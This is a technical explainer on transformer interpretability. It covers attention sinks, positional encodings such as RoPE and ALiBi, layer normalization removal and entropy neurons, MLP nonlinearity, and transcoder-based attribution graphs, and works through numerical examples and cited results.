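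Another account is that the sink provides a constant output, which fits Sun and colleagues' view of massive activations as bias terms. If the value at the sink is nearly the same on every prompt, a head that attends to it adds a nearly fixed vector. This is compatible with the sink being a resting position, which is the special case where that vector is close to zero. A sink with small values may also help keep the vectors at different positions distinct, because the head would otherwise add an average of many tokens to each of them.

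A sink can matter a great deal even though it contributes little to the head's output. In the example with no match, deleting the start token raises the weight on each of the other 100 tokens to 0.01, about 31 times what it was, so the head writes the average of their values. The start token is therefore important by a deletion test but unimportant by value-weighted attention. Both results are correct, because the token adds little itself but keeps the head from writing much else.

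### When a pattern can be read directly

Elhage and colleagues give a partial answer to the dispute, for attention-only models. If a head acts alone, its pattern shows which tokens it takes information from, and its OV circuit shows how each one affects the logits. Jain and Wallace's simple models, where attention agreed best with other measures, are close to this case.

Composition makes an attention pattern misleading in two ways. With Q- or K-composition, the pattern shows where a head attends but not why, which depends on what earlier heads wrote. For example, you can't tell from an induction head's pattern that the head depends on a previous-token head, whose own pattern looks unimportant. With V-composition, the information a head moves may come from a different token than the one it attends to.

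Luger and colleagues found a clear example of K-composition in the head that reacts to places that don't belong. In a text about a trip to Zambia, this head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase, with a weight of 0.87. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they replaced it with other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The largest term in the original attention score paired an Ivory Coast feature in the query with a Zambian feature at "a". An earlier head had written the Zambian feature at "a" by attending from that word to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit.

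## Positional encodings

If an attention head scores tokens only by their content, its output doesn't depend on the order of the earlier tokens. When two of them trade places, their attention weights trade places too, and the weighted sum of values stays the same. A single layer of such heads would write the same output at the full stops of "The dog chased the cat." and "The cat chased the dog."

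Without position information, both copies of A in the sequence START A A have the same key, so they get equal weights, and neither weight can exceed one half. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024) used this example in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* to prove that a single head without position information can't reliably attend to the previous token. Induction heads usually depend on a head that attends to the previous token, so the way a model encodes position matters for its circuits.

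### Position vectors in the residual stream

GPT-2 adds a position vector p to each token's embedding e. If we leave out layer normalization, the score of a first-layer head (before the division by 8) splits into four terms:

```
(e_i + p_i)^T W_QK (e_j + p_j)

    =  e_i^T W_QK e_j        content-content
    +  e_i^T W_QK p_j        content-position
    +  p_i^T W_QK e_j        position-content
    +  p_i^T W_QK p_j        position-position
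```

The first term is the entry from the expanded QK circuit. The second makes a token attend more to certain positions, such as the start of the text, and the third makes certain positions attend more to certain tokens. The fourth is the same for every text. In GPT-2 small, it is a 1,024 by 1,024 table for each first-layer head, small enough to plot in full.

Positional encodings also affect the other circuits. The head moves W_OV p_j along with W_OV e_j, and the direct path adds W_U p_i to the logits.

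### Finding the previous token with a rotation

Vaswani and colleagues built their position vectors from sines and cosines. For each of many frequencies ω, p_i contains the pair (cos ωi, sin ωi). Moving one token to the right is then the same as rotating every pair by its own ω. Let R be this rotation for a single pair. Since R p_j = p_{j+1},

```
p_i^T R p_j = cos( ω (i − j − 1) )
```

This score is largest when j = i − 1, so a head whose W_QK contains R tends to attend to the previous token. With ω = 1, the score is 1 for the previous token and 0.54 for both the current token and the one two back. But it is 0.96 for the token seven back, because the cosine nearly repeats after six steps. Adding a second pair with ω = 0.5 raises the previous token's score to 2 and lowers the score seven back to −0.03. A head therefore needs several frequencies to single out one position in a long text.

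Elhage and colleagues point out that a model can also learn position vectors of this form. One of the positional heads in their one-layer models attended to either the present token or the previous one.

Those models, unusually, added the sinusoids just before multiplying by W_Q and W_K in every layer, and left them out of the values and the residual stream. The attention scores still have all four terms, but the OV circuit has only content. A token therefore starts with the same residual vector at every position, and the table W_U W_OV W_E fully describes what a first-layer head can write. In GPT-2, a direction in the stream might instead encode a token's position, and a head might copy that position to another token.

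### Rotary encoding: one matrix per distance

Rotary position encoding (RoPE), which Su and colleagues introduced in 2021, also keeps position vectors out of the stream. It divides the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The two rotations combine into one that depends only on the offset d = j − i:

```
(R_i q_i)^T (R_j k_j) = q_i^T R_d k_j = x_i^T ( W_Q^T R_d W_K ) x_j
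```

The rotation turns the single matrix W_QK into a family of matrices, one for each offset. They all come from the same W_Q and W_K, so each still has a rank of at most the head's width. *SVD-Attention* (2026) notes that the rotation can't make a head read a direction that W_Q or W_K doesn't already read.

If φ is the angle from the query to the key in one pair, that pair adds |q| |k| cos(φ + ωd) to the score. Take a query and a key of length 2. The table compares a fast pair (1 radian per token) with a slow one (0.0001 radians per token):

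| Tokens back | Fast pair, φ = 0 | Fast pair, φ = 1 | Slow pair, φ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 2.16 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 2 | −1.66 | 2.16 | 4.00 |
| 100 | 3.45 | 0.16 | 4.00 |
| 10,000 | −3.81 | −3.09 | 2.16 |

The slow pair gives nearly the same score at any ordinary distance, so it can compare content. The fast pair's score changes too quickly with distance to do this, but it peaks at the previous token if the key is turned ahead by 1 radian. If every query and every key in a head is the same apart from this turn, the head attends by position alone.

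Rotary encoding also gives the coordinates of queries and keys more meaning. Without it, a change of basis by any invertible matrix M leaves the attention scores the same, but with it, M must also commute with the rotations. When all the frequencies differ, M can only rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. Each pair can therefore be identified by its frequency, though a single coordinate still has no fixed meaning.

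### Which frequencies heads use

Barbero and colleagues examined Gemma 7B, whose heads have 128 pairs with frequencies from 1 down to about 1/10,000 radians per token. They measured the average length of each pair in the queries and keys, because the product of the two lengths limits how much a pair can add to the score. Most of the length was in the slowest pairs. The fast pairs were most active in the first and last layers. Two heads stood out in the first layer, one attending to the present token and the other to the previous token. Their queries and keys closely resembled the construction in the table. They also found a similar concentration of length in the slow pairs of Llama 3.1 8B.

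Another head in Gemma used both high and low frequencies. It attended to the previous token if that token was an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start token. The researchers believe that its fast pairs detect the previous position and that a slow band handles attention to the start token.

These findings count against the usual explanation of rotary encoding, that it makes attention fade with distance. Attention does fade if the query and key are aligned before the encoding rotates them. But for independent random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance, and a head can rotate its keys so that the score peaks at any given distance.

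Slow pairs aren't perfectly stable either. At 1/10,000 radians per token, a pair makes about two full turns over a context of 128,000 tokens, so a match can turn into a mismatch. Barbero and colleagues therefore trained 2-billion-parameter models in which the slowest quarter of the pairs didn't rotate at all. Perplexity on Wikipedia text fell from 4.463 to 4.441, compared with 4.859 for a model without any positional encoding, and hardly changed on a second dataset. The gain is very small, but it shows that a model can work without these rotations, at least in the 8,000-token contexts they tested. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) argues that the conflict can't be fully resolved in long contexts. Attention can't distinguish neighbouring positions if fast pairs have too little weight, but a preference for one token over another can reverse if they have too much.

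Long vectors show only that a pair could matter, so later researchers intervened on the pairs. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, Bayram (2026) hid a random passphrase in a long text and asked models to repeat it. Zeroing the 32 slowest-rotating of 128 query and key coordinates in the retrieval heads reduced recall from 1.00 to 0.18. Zeroing 32 random coordinates reduced it only to 0.98, and other heads in the same layers showed no such effect. The direction of the result held in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, though some of those tests used a single run. Chiang and Yogatama had earlier found the same dependence on slow pairs in long-context question answering.

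The evidence about fast pairs is less consistent. Urrutia, Salas and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers*, call a head positional if its scores stay in place when the keys swap positions, and symbolic if the scores move with the keys. They proved that a head can be both only if its attention is uniform. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families, symbolic heads used low frequencies, as expected. Positional heads used moderately high frequencies, while the highest frequencies were associated with nearly uniform attention.

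This disagrees with Barbero and colleagues about the top of the frequency range. Part of the disagreement may come from how Urrutia and colleagues measured attention. They averaged it over blocks of tokens, and a fast oscillation largely cancels within a block. *Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (2026) studied previous-token heads. In a Llama model, the part of these heads' scores that distinguishes "before" from "after" was concentrated at high frequencies, which supports Barbero and colleagues' account for these heads.

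### Analysing a family of matrices

Weight analysis is harder when a head has a different QK matrix for every distance. The simplest approach is to choose distance zero, where R_d is the identity and the matrix is W_Q^T W_K again. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) used this matrix in a toy model with rotary encoding, and the matrix's singular vectors still matched the features that didn't depend on position. Training had put those features in slow pairs, where the choice of distance hardly matters. But using distance zero can be misleading for a previous-token head. In the table above, the middle column is 2.16 at distance zero and 4.00 one token back.

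One could also average the family of matrices over many distances. Averaging R_d over distances 0 to 99 shrinks a pair of dimensions that rotates by 1 radian per token to about 0.5% of its strength, but leaves the slowest pair almost unchanged. The average matrix therefore summarizes content matching reasonably well but omits most of a positional head's behavior.

For a single prompt, no approximation is necessary because every distance is known. In ACC++, the circuit-tracing method, Franco and colleagues move the rotations from the matrix into the token vectors:

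```
x'_i = W_Q^+ R_i W_Q x_i        x'_j = W_K^+ R_j W_K x_j        score = x'_i^T W_QK x'_j
```

Here W^+ is the pseudo-inverse, which undoes W as far as possible. The drawback is that the same residual vector becomes a different x' at each position.

The fourth approach separates the frequencies. The score is a sum over pairs, so a researcher can add up the fast and slow pairs separately and see which determine where the head attends. This works for positional heads, content heads, and heads that mix the two, such as the one that looks for apostrophes.

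### Distance biases and models without encoding

ALiBi ("attention with linear biases"), which Press and colleagues introduced in 2021, leaves queries and keys alone and subtracts a penalty from the score:

```
score = x_i^T W_QK x_j / 8  −  m (i − j)
```

The slope m is a fixed number for each head. This is the easiest scheme to analyse, because the head keeps a single W_QK and position adds a term that doesn't depend on content. In the softmax, the penalty multiplies a token's weight by e^(−m(i−j)) before the weights are rescaled to sum to one. With m = 0.5, a token ten places back needs a score 5 higher than the current token's to receive the same weight.

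A linear penalty always gives the nearer of two identical tokens a higher attention score. In the sequence START A A, the second A therefore attends more to itself than to the first A. This means a first-layer head with ALiBi can't be a reliable previous-token head either. A head in a later layer can be more reliable if earlier heads have made the two copies different.

Some models have no positional encoding but can still compute position using the causal mask. Suppose that a first-layer head attends equally to every token it can see, and that the start token has a value of 1 in some direction while every other token has a value of 0. At position i the head writes 1/i in that direction, which is 0.5 at position 2 and 0.1 at position 10. Later heads can use this number as a position, so the four-term split applies again, with a position vector that the model has computed. Neighboring positions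 become harder to distinguish later in the sequence, since the values at positions 100 and 101 differ by only about 0.0001.

Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the causal mask is enough in principle to recover absolute positions. Barbero and colleagues think the proof has limited practical relevance because it relies on a theorem that sufficiently large networks can approximate any continuous function. The mask also affects models with other encodings. A rotary model starts without positions in its residual stream, but its heads could use the mask to write them there.

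### Induction by position arithmetic

The usual induction circuit moves the identity of each token one place forward, into the next token's key. If position vectors are in the residual stream, a model can move an address instead. Take START A B C A, with positions 0 to 4:

1. At the last A, a first-layer head attends to the earlier A and copies its position vector, p_1.
2. A second-layer head builds its query from p_1. Its W_QK contains a rotation by one step, so the query matches p_2.
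3. The head attends to B, at position 2, and raises B's logit.

The first head must match identical tokens but attend more strongly to the earlier A than to the present one, which is possible through the position terms in its attention score. The second head uses Q-composition rather than K-composition, and the circuit has no previous-token head. Searching GPT-2 only for K-composition with a previous-token head would miss this circuit.

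Elhage and colleagues note that their models couldn't use this method, because W_OV can't copy a position vector that isn't in the residual stream. The same is true of rotary models, unless earlier heads have reconstructed positions from the mask. A result about induction in GPT-2 may therefore not hold for a rotary model, even if the two models have similar attention patterns.

### Rotating the values

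In standard rotary attention, distance affects how much a head takes from a token, but not what it takes. García-Castellanos, Weiler and Bekkers (2026), in *RoVE*, extend the rotation to the values and undo the destination's rotation after summing them:

```
h_i = Σ_j A[i,j] ( W_O R_d W_V ) x_j          d = j − i
```

The OV circuit also becomes a family of matrices. In the path expansion of a one-layer model, a head has one term for each offset, and each term has its own table of effects on the logits. For example, "keep" can affect the logit for "mind" differently from three tokens away than from ten. Freezing the attention pattern still makes the model linear, because the rotations depend only on position.

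This also complicates the eigenvalue test for copying. Suppose a head copies a two-dimensional signal through a pair that rotates by 1 radian per token. It writes the signal unchanged at distance zero, but writes nearly its negative at a distance of three tokens. Positive eigenvalues of W_O W_V would then be weak evidence of how the head behaves at nonzero distances.

García-Castellanos and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 124 and 354 million parameters on texts of 1,024 tokens. In the larger model, rotating the values lowered perplexity at that length only slightly, from 15.64 to 15.52, but raised a score for learning from examples in the prompt from 0.166 to 0.186. With a standard adjustment of the frequencies for longer texts, perplexity at 4,096 tokens was 18.4, compared with 48.6 for ordinary rotary encoding. The researchers haven't established why the advantage grows with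 length.

The operation also appears in a large model, DeepSeek-V4, which uses the same vectors as keys and values. Rotating the keys therefore rotates the values too, and the model applies an inverse rotation to the attention output to keep positions relative. As a result, its OV circuits depend on the distance between tokens, although its designers added the inverse rotation as a correction.

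## Layer normalization

Most of layer normalization merges into neighbouring weights and does not complicate path expansion. The exception is the division by the vector's size, which lets every component affect every later one, even if the virtual weights between them are zero.

### What folds into the weights

Let γ be the gain of a normalization (its learned scales), β its bias and P the matrix that subtracts the mean. If the next operation multiplies by W and adds b, the two steps together are

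```
W LN(x) + b  =  ( W diag(γ) P ) x / σ  +  ( W β + b )
```

Both brackets contain only fixed numbers, so a researcher can compute them once and use them as the new weights and bias. This is called folding, and it leaves the model's output unchanged.

Mean subtraction can also be folded into the matrices that write to the stream. If the columns of those matrices, the position vectors and the output biases all have mean zero, the stream always has mean zero and needs no mean subtraction. RMSNorm has no mean subtraction or bias, so only its gain needs folding. After folding, both kinds of normalization reduce to division by σ, as Heimersheim (2024) notes in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*.

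### Interactions through the scale

For a vector with mean zero, σ is its length divided by the square root of its dimension. We can ignore that constant and simply divide by the length. Take a residual vector (4, 0) to which a component adds (0, 3):

| | Vector | Length | Normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (4, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) |
| After | (4, 3) | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) |

The component writes nothing in the first direction, yet it lowers the normalized value there from 1 to 0.8.

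The same happens in the earlier four-dimensional example, where component C read (1, 2) from the stream with or without A's output. A's output lengthens the stream from 2.24 to 9.95, so after normalization C reads (0.10, 0.20) instead of (0.45, 0.89). The virtual weights correctly show that A writes nothing in the directions C reads, but they don't show that A's output shrinks everything C reads.

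### Freezing the scale

Researchers usually freeze σ at the value recorded for each token, as in direct logit attribution. The resulting terms are exact for the original run but only approximate the effect of removing a component.

How much σ changes depends on the component's size and direction. Suppose a component's output is a tenth as long as the stream. If it is orthogonal to the rest of the stream, removing it shortens the stream by only 0.5%, so freezing σ is a good approximation. If it points along the stream, removing it shortens the stream by 10%. For example, subtracting (1, 0) from (10, 0) leaves (9, 0), and (10, 0) and (9, 0) both normalize to (1, 0). Freezing σ would attribute a tenth of every logit to the component, even though removing it has no direct effect on the logits.

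Freezing each token's recorded σ is a much milder change than using one constant for all tokens. Heimersheim notes that σ varies little between ordinary tokens in GPT-2 small but is much larger at the first position and at end-of-text tokens. When he replaced σ with constants in all the normalizations at once, the model broke irreparably, and its loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20. Guessing uniformly among the 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

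### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons affect the output mostly by changing the layer normalization scale. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but hardly change any logit directly. Training penalizes large weights, so these neurons presumably do something useful.

The unembedding matrix of GPT-2 small maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to almost zero, and these "entropy neurons" write almost entirely into those dimensions. Suppose the second coordinate in the table above is one of them, and one token's logit is 5 times the first coordinate while another's is always 0. When a neuron adds (0, 3), the first token's logit falls from 5 to 4. Its probability falls from 99.3% to 98.2%, and the second token becomes more than twice as likely, though their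 order stays the same. Direct logit attribution with a frozen scale would assign the neuron zero contribution to both tokens.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues set neurons to their average activation, once with σ free to change and once with σ held fixed. Fixing σ made little difference to the effect on the loss for 100 random neurons, but made the effect much smaller for six entropy neurons. They found similar neurons in several other models, including LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm.

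One entropy neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model's prediction is correct but prevents very large losses when the model assigns high probability to a wrong token. When a passage repeats, the model's predictions become very confident. Capping the neuron's activation at its average from the first copy reduced the entropy of the predictions during the second copy by up to 70%. Forcing the main induction heads to attend only to the first token made the neuron much less active, so it responds at least partly to induction.

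### What normalization can compute by itself

Small examples show that normalization can do more than adjust confidence. In *Re-Examining LayerNorm* (2022), Eric Winsor describes two operations that combine normalization with a linear step. The first multiplies one coordinate by a large number before normalizing. Normalizing (0.3, 1) gives a first coordinate of 0.29, but multiplying that coordinate by 10 beforehand gives 0.95. The same steps applied to (−0.3, 1) give −0.95, so the operation approximates the sign of the original coordinate.

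The second operation adds a constant before normalizing. If we add 2 to the first coordinate of (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the normalized first coordinates are 1, 0.89 and 1. The first and third points now share a value that differs from the middle one, as with an absolute value. By repeating such steps, a network three units wide learned to separate two interleaved spirals with normalization as its only nonlinearity. Ni, Guo and colleagues proved in *On the Nonlinearity of Layer Normalization* that a network of this width can fit any labelling of m examples if its depth grows in proportion to m.

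Normalization also affects which tokens a head can select. For example, among the keys (3, 0), (0, 3), (−3, −3) and (1, 1), the last is a weighted average of the other three, with weights of 4/9, 4/9 and 1/9. Its score is the same weighted average of their scores, so no query can make it the highest. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) calls such keys "unselectable". After all four keys are scaled to length 1, the query (1, 1) selects the last one. In GPT-2, however, W_K maps the normalized vectors from 768 dimensions to 64, which can make a key unselectable again.

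These results establish what normalization can do in principle. To find out how much a language model needs it, researchers have removed it.

### Removing normalization from GPT-2

Heimersheim replaced σ with a constant in one normalization at a time and trained GPT-2 small for a few steps after each change. He handled the copy that feeds queries and keys separately from the copy that feeds values, because the values were more sensitive. The order was:

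1. the inputs of the MLP layers, from the first layer to the last
2. the inputs for queries and keys
3. the inputs for values
4. the final normalization before the unembedding

Heimersheim initially gave the first position and the end-of-text tokens their own constant, and removed these exceptions at the end. The procedure took about 500 million tokens and two hours on one GPU. The best model without normalization had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, the fine-tuning dataset, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned the same way but with its normalization kept. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. He estimates that a gap of 0.05 is roughly equivalent to shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters.

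Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended this to all four sizes of GPT-2, in the same order. An early version of their procedure worked only on the small model. To stabilize the larger ones, they added an auxiliary loss:

```
λ · average over tokens of ( σ − σ_target )²
```

Here σ is the standard deviation just before the final normalization, and σ_target is its average over all tokens except the first and any end-of-text tokens. The loss pushes tokens towards a common scale, so that one constant can serve for all of them. On a version of the Pile without tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the losses were:

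| GPT-2 | Original | Fine-tuned, normalization kept | Normalization removed | Increase over the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.086 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.096 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.081 |
| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.025 |

Some of the increase comes from the fine-tuning itself. In the large model, removing normalization accounts for only about 0.009 of the 0.081 increase. Longer fine-tuning didn't close the gap between models with and without normalization.

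In GPT-2 medium, the first token's vector normally grows to a length of about 3,600, but after layer normalization was removed, it stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that put at least 30% of their attention on the first token fell only from 55% to 45%, so attention sinks don't depend entirely on the vector growing so long.

### Overconfidence without normalization

On the unfiltered Pile, the XL model without normalization had an average loss of 130, although its median loss was 1.09, close to the original's 1.01. Three of the 10,000 samples caused the high average. In each, the high losses began at a tab, form feed or line break in a combination that the fine-tuning text didn't contain, and they reached the millions on single tokens. Such losses are possible because nothing limits the logits without normalization. With normalization, the final vector always has about the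 same length before the gain is applied, which puts an upper bound on every logit.

The models were also somewhat overconfident on ordinary text. In GPT-2 medium, the average entropy of the predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. Baroni and colleagues found the same three strongest entropy neurons in the models with and without normalization, but setting them to their averages no longer affected the loss in the models without it, which supports the explanation of Stolfo and colleagues. The neurons' lost effect doesn't fully explain the worse predictions, though. Disabling them in a fine-tuned GPT-2 small that kept its normalization lowered its entropy to that of the normalization-free model, but the two models' losses still differed by about 0.06.

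Heimersheim concludes that freezing the scale probably doesn't hide important behaviour, since a model can adapt to a constant scale fairly easily. But a model that can learn to work without the division may still have used it before retraining, as it clearly did in the case of the entropy neurons.

### How accurate is frozen-scale attribution?

Baroni and colleagues used these models to measure the error of direct logit attribution. For every head in GPT-2 small, they compared its attribution term with the change in the correct token's logit when they subtracted the head's output from the final vector and recomputed σ:

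```
attribution term:   W_U c / σ                             σ recorded in the original run
direct effect:      W_U LN( x ) − W_U LN( x − c )         σ recomputed
```

The first line assumes folded weights. The average difference was 49% of the average direct effect. It was 58% in the model that had the same fine-tuning but kept its normalization. In the normalization-free model it was necessarily 0, because the two lines are identical when σ is constant.

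The 49% figure is a reason not to read attribution terms as the exact effects of removing a head, but it applies to the logit of a single token. The error may be smaller for a difference between two logits, as with self-repair.

Baroni and colleagues found that attribution patching was about equally accurate with and without layer normalization. They applied it to the residual stream before each layer, using 480 prompts for indirect object identification. The method estimates the effect of copying an activation from one prompt into a run on another by multiplying the difference between the two activations by a gradient, which avoids a separate run for every component. Normalization had seemed a likely source of error because stretching a vector doesn't change its normalized version, so the gradient is zero along the vector's own direction. Since removing normalization made little difference,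 most of the error probably comes from other nonlinear functions.

### Evidence beyond GPT-2

Most newer models use RMSNorm, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). RMSNorm also divides by a scale, so these models have interactions through the scale too, and the entropy neurons in LLaMA2 7B are direct evidence of one such interaction. The 49% figure doesn't carry over to these models because it depends on how long each head's output is relative to the stream and how closely the two align. The successful removal of normalization from GPT-2 also doesn't show that it would be as easy to remove from a much larger model.

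Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, provide some evidence from small RMSNorm models. They trained models with 1 to 30 million parameters on children's stories and gradually replaced normalization during training:

```
g · RMSNorm(x)  +  (1 − g) · ( fixed rescaling of x )          g falls from 1 to 0
```

One gate g controlled all the layers at once. Removing every normalization except the final one raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%, and removing all of them raised it by 0.8 to 1.8%.

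The final normalization has a separate role, which is to prevent the model from raising its confidence just by lengthening the final vector. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 2 and its only competitor has 0, so the correct token's probability is 88%. Without normalization, doubling the vector's length would double both logits and raise the probability to 98%, although the model had learned nothing new. When the normalization was removed, the logits grew rapidly in training until the researchers added a loss that held the vector's scale near a fixed target.

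Kanavalau and colleagues also fine-tuned the GPT-2 models with this method. The XL model's loss on the unfiltered Pile was 2.53 with the final normalization and 2.65 without it, compared with 2.47 for ordinary fine-tuning. The loss of 130 was therefore not an inevitable result of removing normalization. They caution that their pre-training results may not extend to models with billions of parameters and that they didn't test the extreme activations found in large models.

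*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalizations from a model of GPT-2's size that used sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero. The loss rose by only 0.0087. This shows that removing normalization doesn't depend on softmax, but not that it works at a larger scale.

### Dynamic Tanh

A different approach replaces normalization with another function from the start. Dynamic Tanh, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies tanh(αx) to each coordinate separately, with a learned α. *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers* (2026) reports that a related function, Derf, did better than Dynamic Tanh, LayerNorm and RMSNorm on images, speech and DNA sequences.

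These functions remove the shared scale, so an output in one coordinate no longer weakens the others. But they don't make the model linear. If α is 1 and two components each add 1 to a coordinate, the result is tanh(2), or 0.96, while tanh(1) + tanh(1) is 1.52. To treat the model as linear, a researcher would have to freeze a separate factor for every coordinate instead of one for the whole vector. Applying a function to each coordinate also breaks the rotational symmetry of the residual stream, so the architecture itself gives the stream a privileged basis.

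## MLP layers

An MLP layer causes the same difficulty as Dynamic Tanh, because it applies a nonlinear function to each number separately. Suppose that two attention heads supply a neuron with inputs of 1 and −1, and that the neuron uses ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero:

```
ReLU( 1 + (−1) )     = ReLU(0) = 0
ReLU(1) + ReLU(−1)   = 1 + 0   = 1
```

The neuron outputs 0, but adding up a separate path for each head would give 1. Path expansion therefore stops at the MLP layer, which holds about two thirds of a standard layer's parameters.

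### Paths into and out of a neuron

The expansion still works up to the activation function. A neuron's input is a linear function of the residual stream, so in the first layer (without normalization and biases) the inputs to all the neurons are

```
input_i = W_in W_E t_i  +  Σ_h Σ_j A^h[i,j] ( W_in W_OV^h W_E ) t_j
```

This is the formula for a one-layer model's logits with W_in in place of W_U. The first matrix gives the effect of the present token on each neuron, and the others give the effect of any token that a head attends to. Elhage and colleagues compare these neurons, which have one set of weights for each head, to neurons in an image network, which have one set for each relative position.

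W_U W_out gives each neuron's direct effect on the logits. For neurons in the last MLP layer, this is the whole effect, apart from the final normalization. Neurons in earlier layers also influence later layers.

The activation function lets a neuron do what a single attention layer can't, such as promoting "mind" after "keep … in" but not after "keep … at". Suppose that the present token "in" adds 2 to a neuron's input, attention to an earlier "keep" adds 2, and the bias is −3:

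| Text | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "in" without "keep" | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| "keep … at" | 2 − 3 = −1 | 0 |
| "keep … in" | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 1 |

The neuron responds only to the combination, so neither path has an effect of its own that one could write down as a term.

In a deeper model, the expansion has to restart at every neuron. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons and about 620 million virtual weights between neurons in different layers, not counting connections through attention heads.

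### How often the nonlinearity matters

The MLP nonlinearity may be unnecessary for many computations. In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced MLP computations with a fixed matrix wherever a simple classifier judged that the matrix would suffice. In GPT-2 models, this worked for 25 to 56% of the computations and raised perplexity by less than 1%. In those cases, path expansion could continue through the MLP layer.

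However, nobody can list those cases in advance. Balogh listed the tokens that seemed to need the nonlinear computation in one body of text, and found almost no correlation (below 0.05) with the tokens that needed it in another. The same token needed it in some contexts and not in others. The classifier's decision is also a nonlinear function of the residual stream, so the combined model isn't linear either.

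### MLP layers as key-value memories

Mor Geva and colleagues proposed in 2021 that an MLP layer works like a memory. If k_m is row m of W_in and v_m is column m of W_out, then

```
MLP(x) = Σ_m g( k_m · x ) v_m
```

Each neuron compares the residual vector with a "key" and adds a "value" in proportion to the match. This resembles attention, except that the keys and values are set during training and the weights don't have to sum to one. For each key sampled from a 16-layer model, annotators found at least one pattern in the texts that activated it most strongly, such as a shared last word in early layers or a shared topic in later ones. In 2022, Geva and colleagues projected the values through the unembedding and found that many promoted a group of related tokens.

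The formula is exact, but calling each neuron a memory assumes that it stores one thing. The annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. Many neurons are polysemantic: they respond to several unrelated properties. A polysemantic neuron writes the same value for all of them, so its effect on the output can be understood only together with other neurons that cancel the unwanted part.

Elhage and colleagues had expected MLP neurons to be easier to interpret than the residual stream because they have a privileged basis, but struggled to form hypotheses about most neurons. The exception was a group of neurons about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to short phrases with similar meanings.

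### Leaving each MLP layer whole

One way around the obstacle is to treat each MLP layer as a single unit and expand only the connections between layers. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) did this for small two-layer models in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. The training sequences came from a fixed set of Markov chains, in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state. A model can predict such a sequence by counting the transitions between states so far, or by recognizing which chain produced it.

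The two attention layers, the two MLP layers and the output each read the embedding and everything written before them, which makes 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 connections. Splitting the attention layers into their parts gives 23. (The same count of 15 becomes 325 for GPT-2 small.) The researchers then looked for a circuit:

1. Run the model on 512 sequences and save the vector that each connection carries.
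2. Replace one connection's vector with its average over the sequences, and measure how much the predictions change.
3. Keep the connections whose normalized effect is above 0.25.
4. Disable all the others together, then add or remove single connections to check the result.

In a model that had memorized 32 chains, the first attention layer brought in the previous state, and the first MLP layer encoded each pair of neighbouring states. The second attention layer averaged these encodings, and the second MLP layer used the average and the current state to predict the next one.

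The first MLP layer has to be nonlinear for this to work. Suppose one chain alternates between A and B, while another produces A or B at random with equal probability. Both produce A half the time. If a pair of consecutive states were encoded as the sum of one vector per state, the average encoding would be the same for both chains. A neuron that responds only to the pair AA can distinguish them, because AA never occurs in the alternating chain.

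When Gibson and colleagues took the average from one chain's sequence and inserted it while the model processed another chain's sequence, the model predicted according to the first chain. This supports their account of what the average contains. But with 64 or 128 chains, the model performed poorly when restricted to the circuit, and recovering its performance required many more connections. The method also doesn't show which neurons encode a pair or how.

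### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Transcoders can replace the MLP layers. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to several layers. To analyze a prompt, they froze the attention patterns and normalization scales, and added an error term at every layer and token equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's approximation.

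The input to each feature is then a sum of contributions from earlier features, embeddings and error terms. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, leaving out the parts with little influence on the output. The features still have an activation function, but no MLP neurons lie between one feature and the next, so every connection is linear.

Suppose an MLP layer outputs (3, 1), the transcoder's features supply (2, 1), and a later feature reads with the weights (2, −1). The transcoder's features contribute 3 to the later feature's input, and the error term, which is the remaining (1, 0), contributes 2. The total of 5 is exact, but two fifths of it is unexplained because a graph can't trace an error term back any further.

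The error terms make the total correct however poor the transcoder is, so tests of faithfulness have to measure something other than the total. When Ameisen and colleagues left out the error terms, the transcoder version of an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. They also changed features inside the original model and checked whether later features responded as the graph predicted. The agreement generally got worse over more layers.

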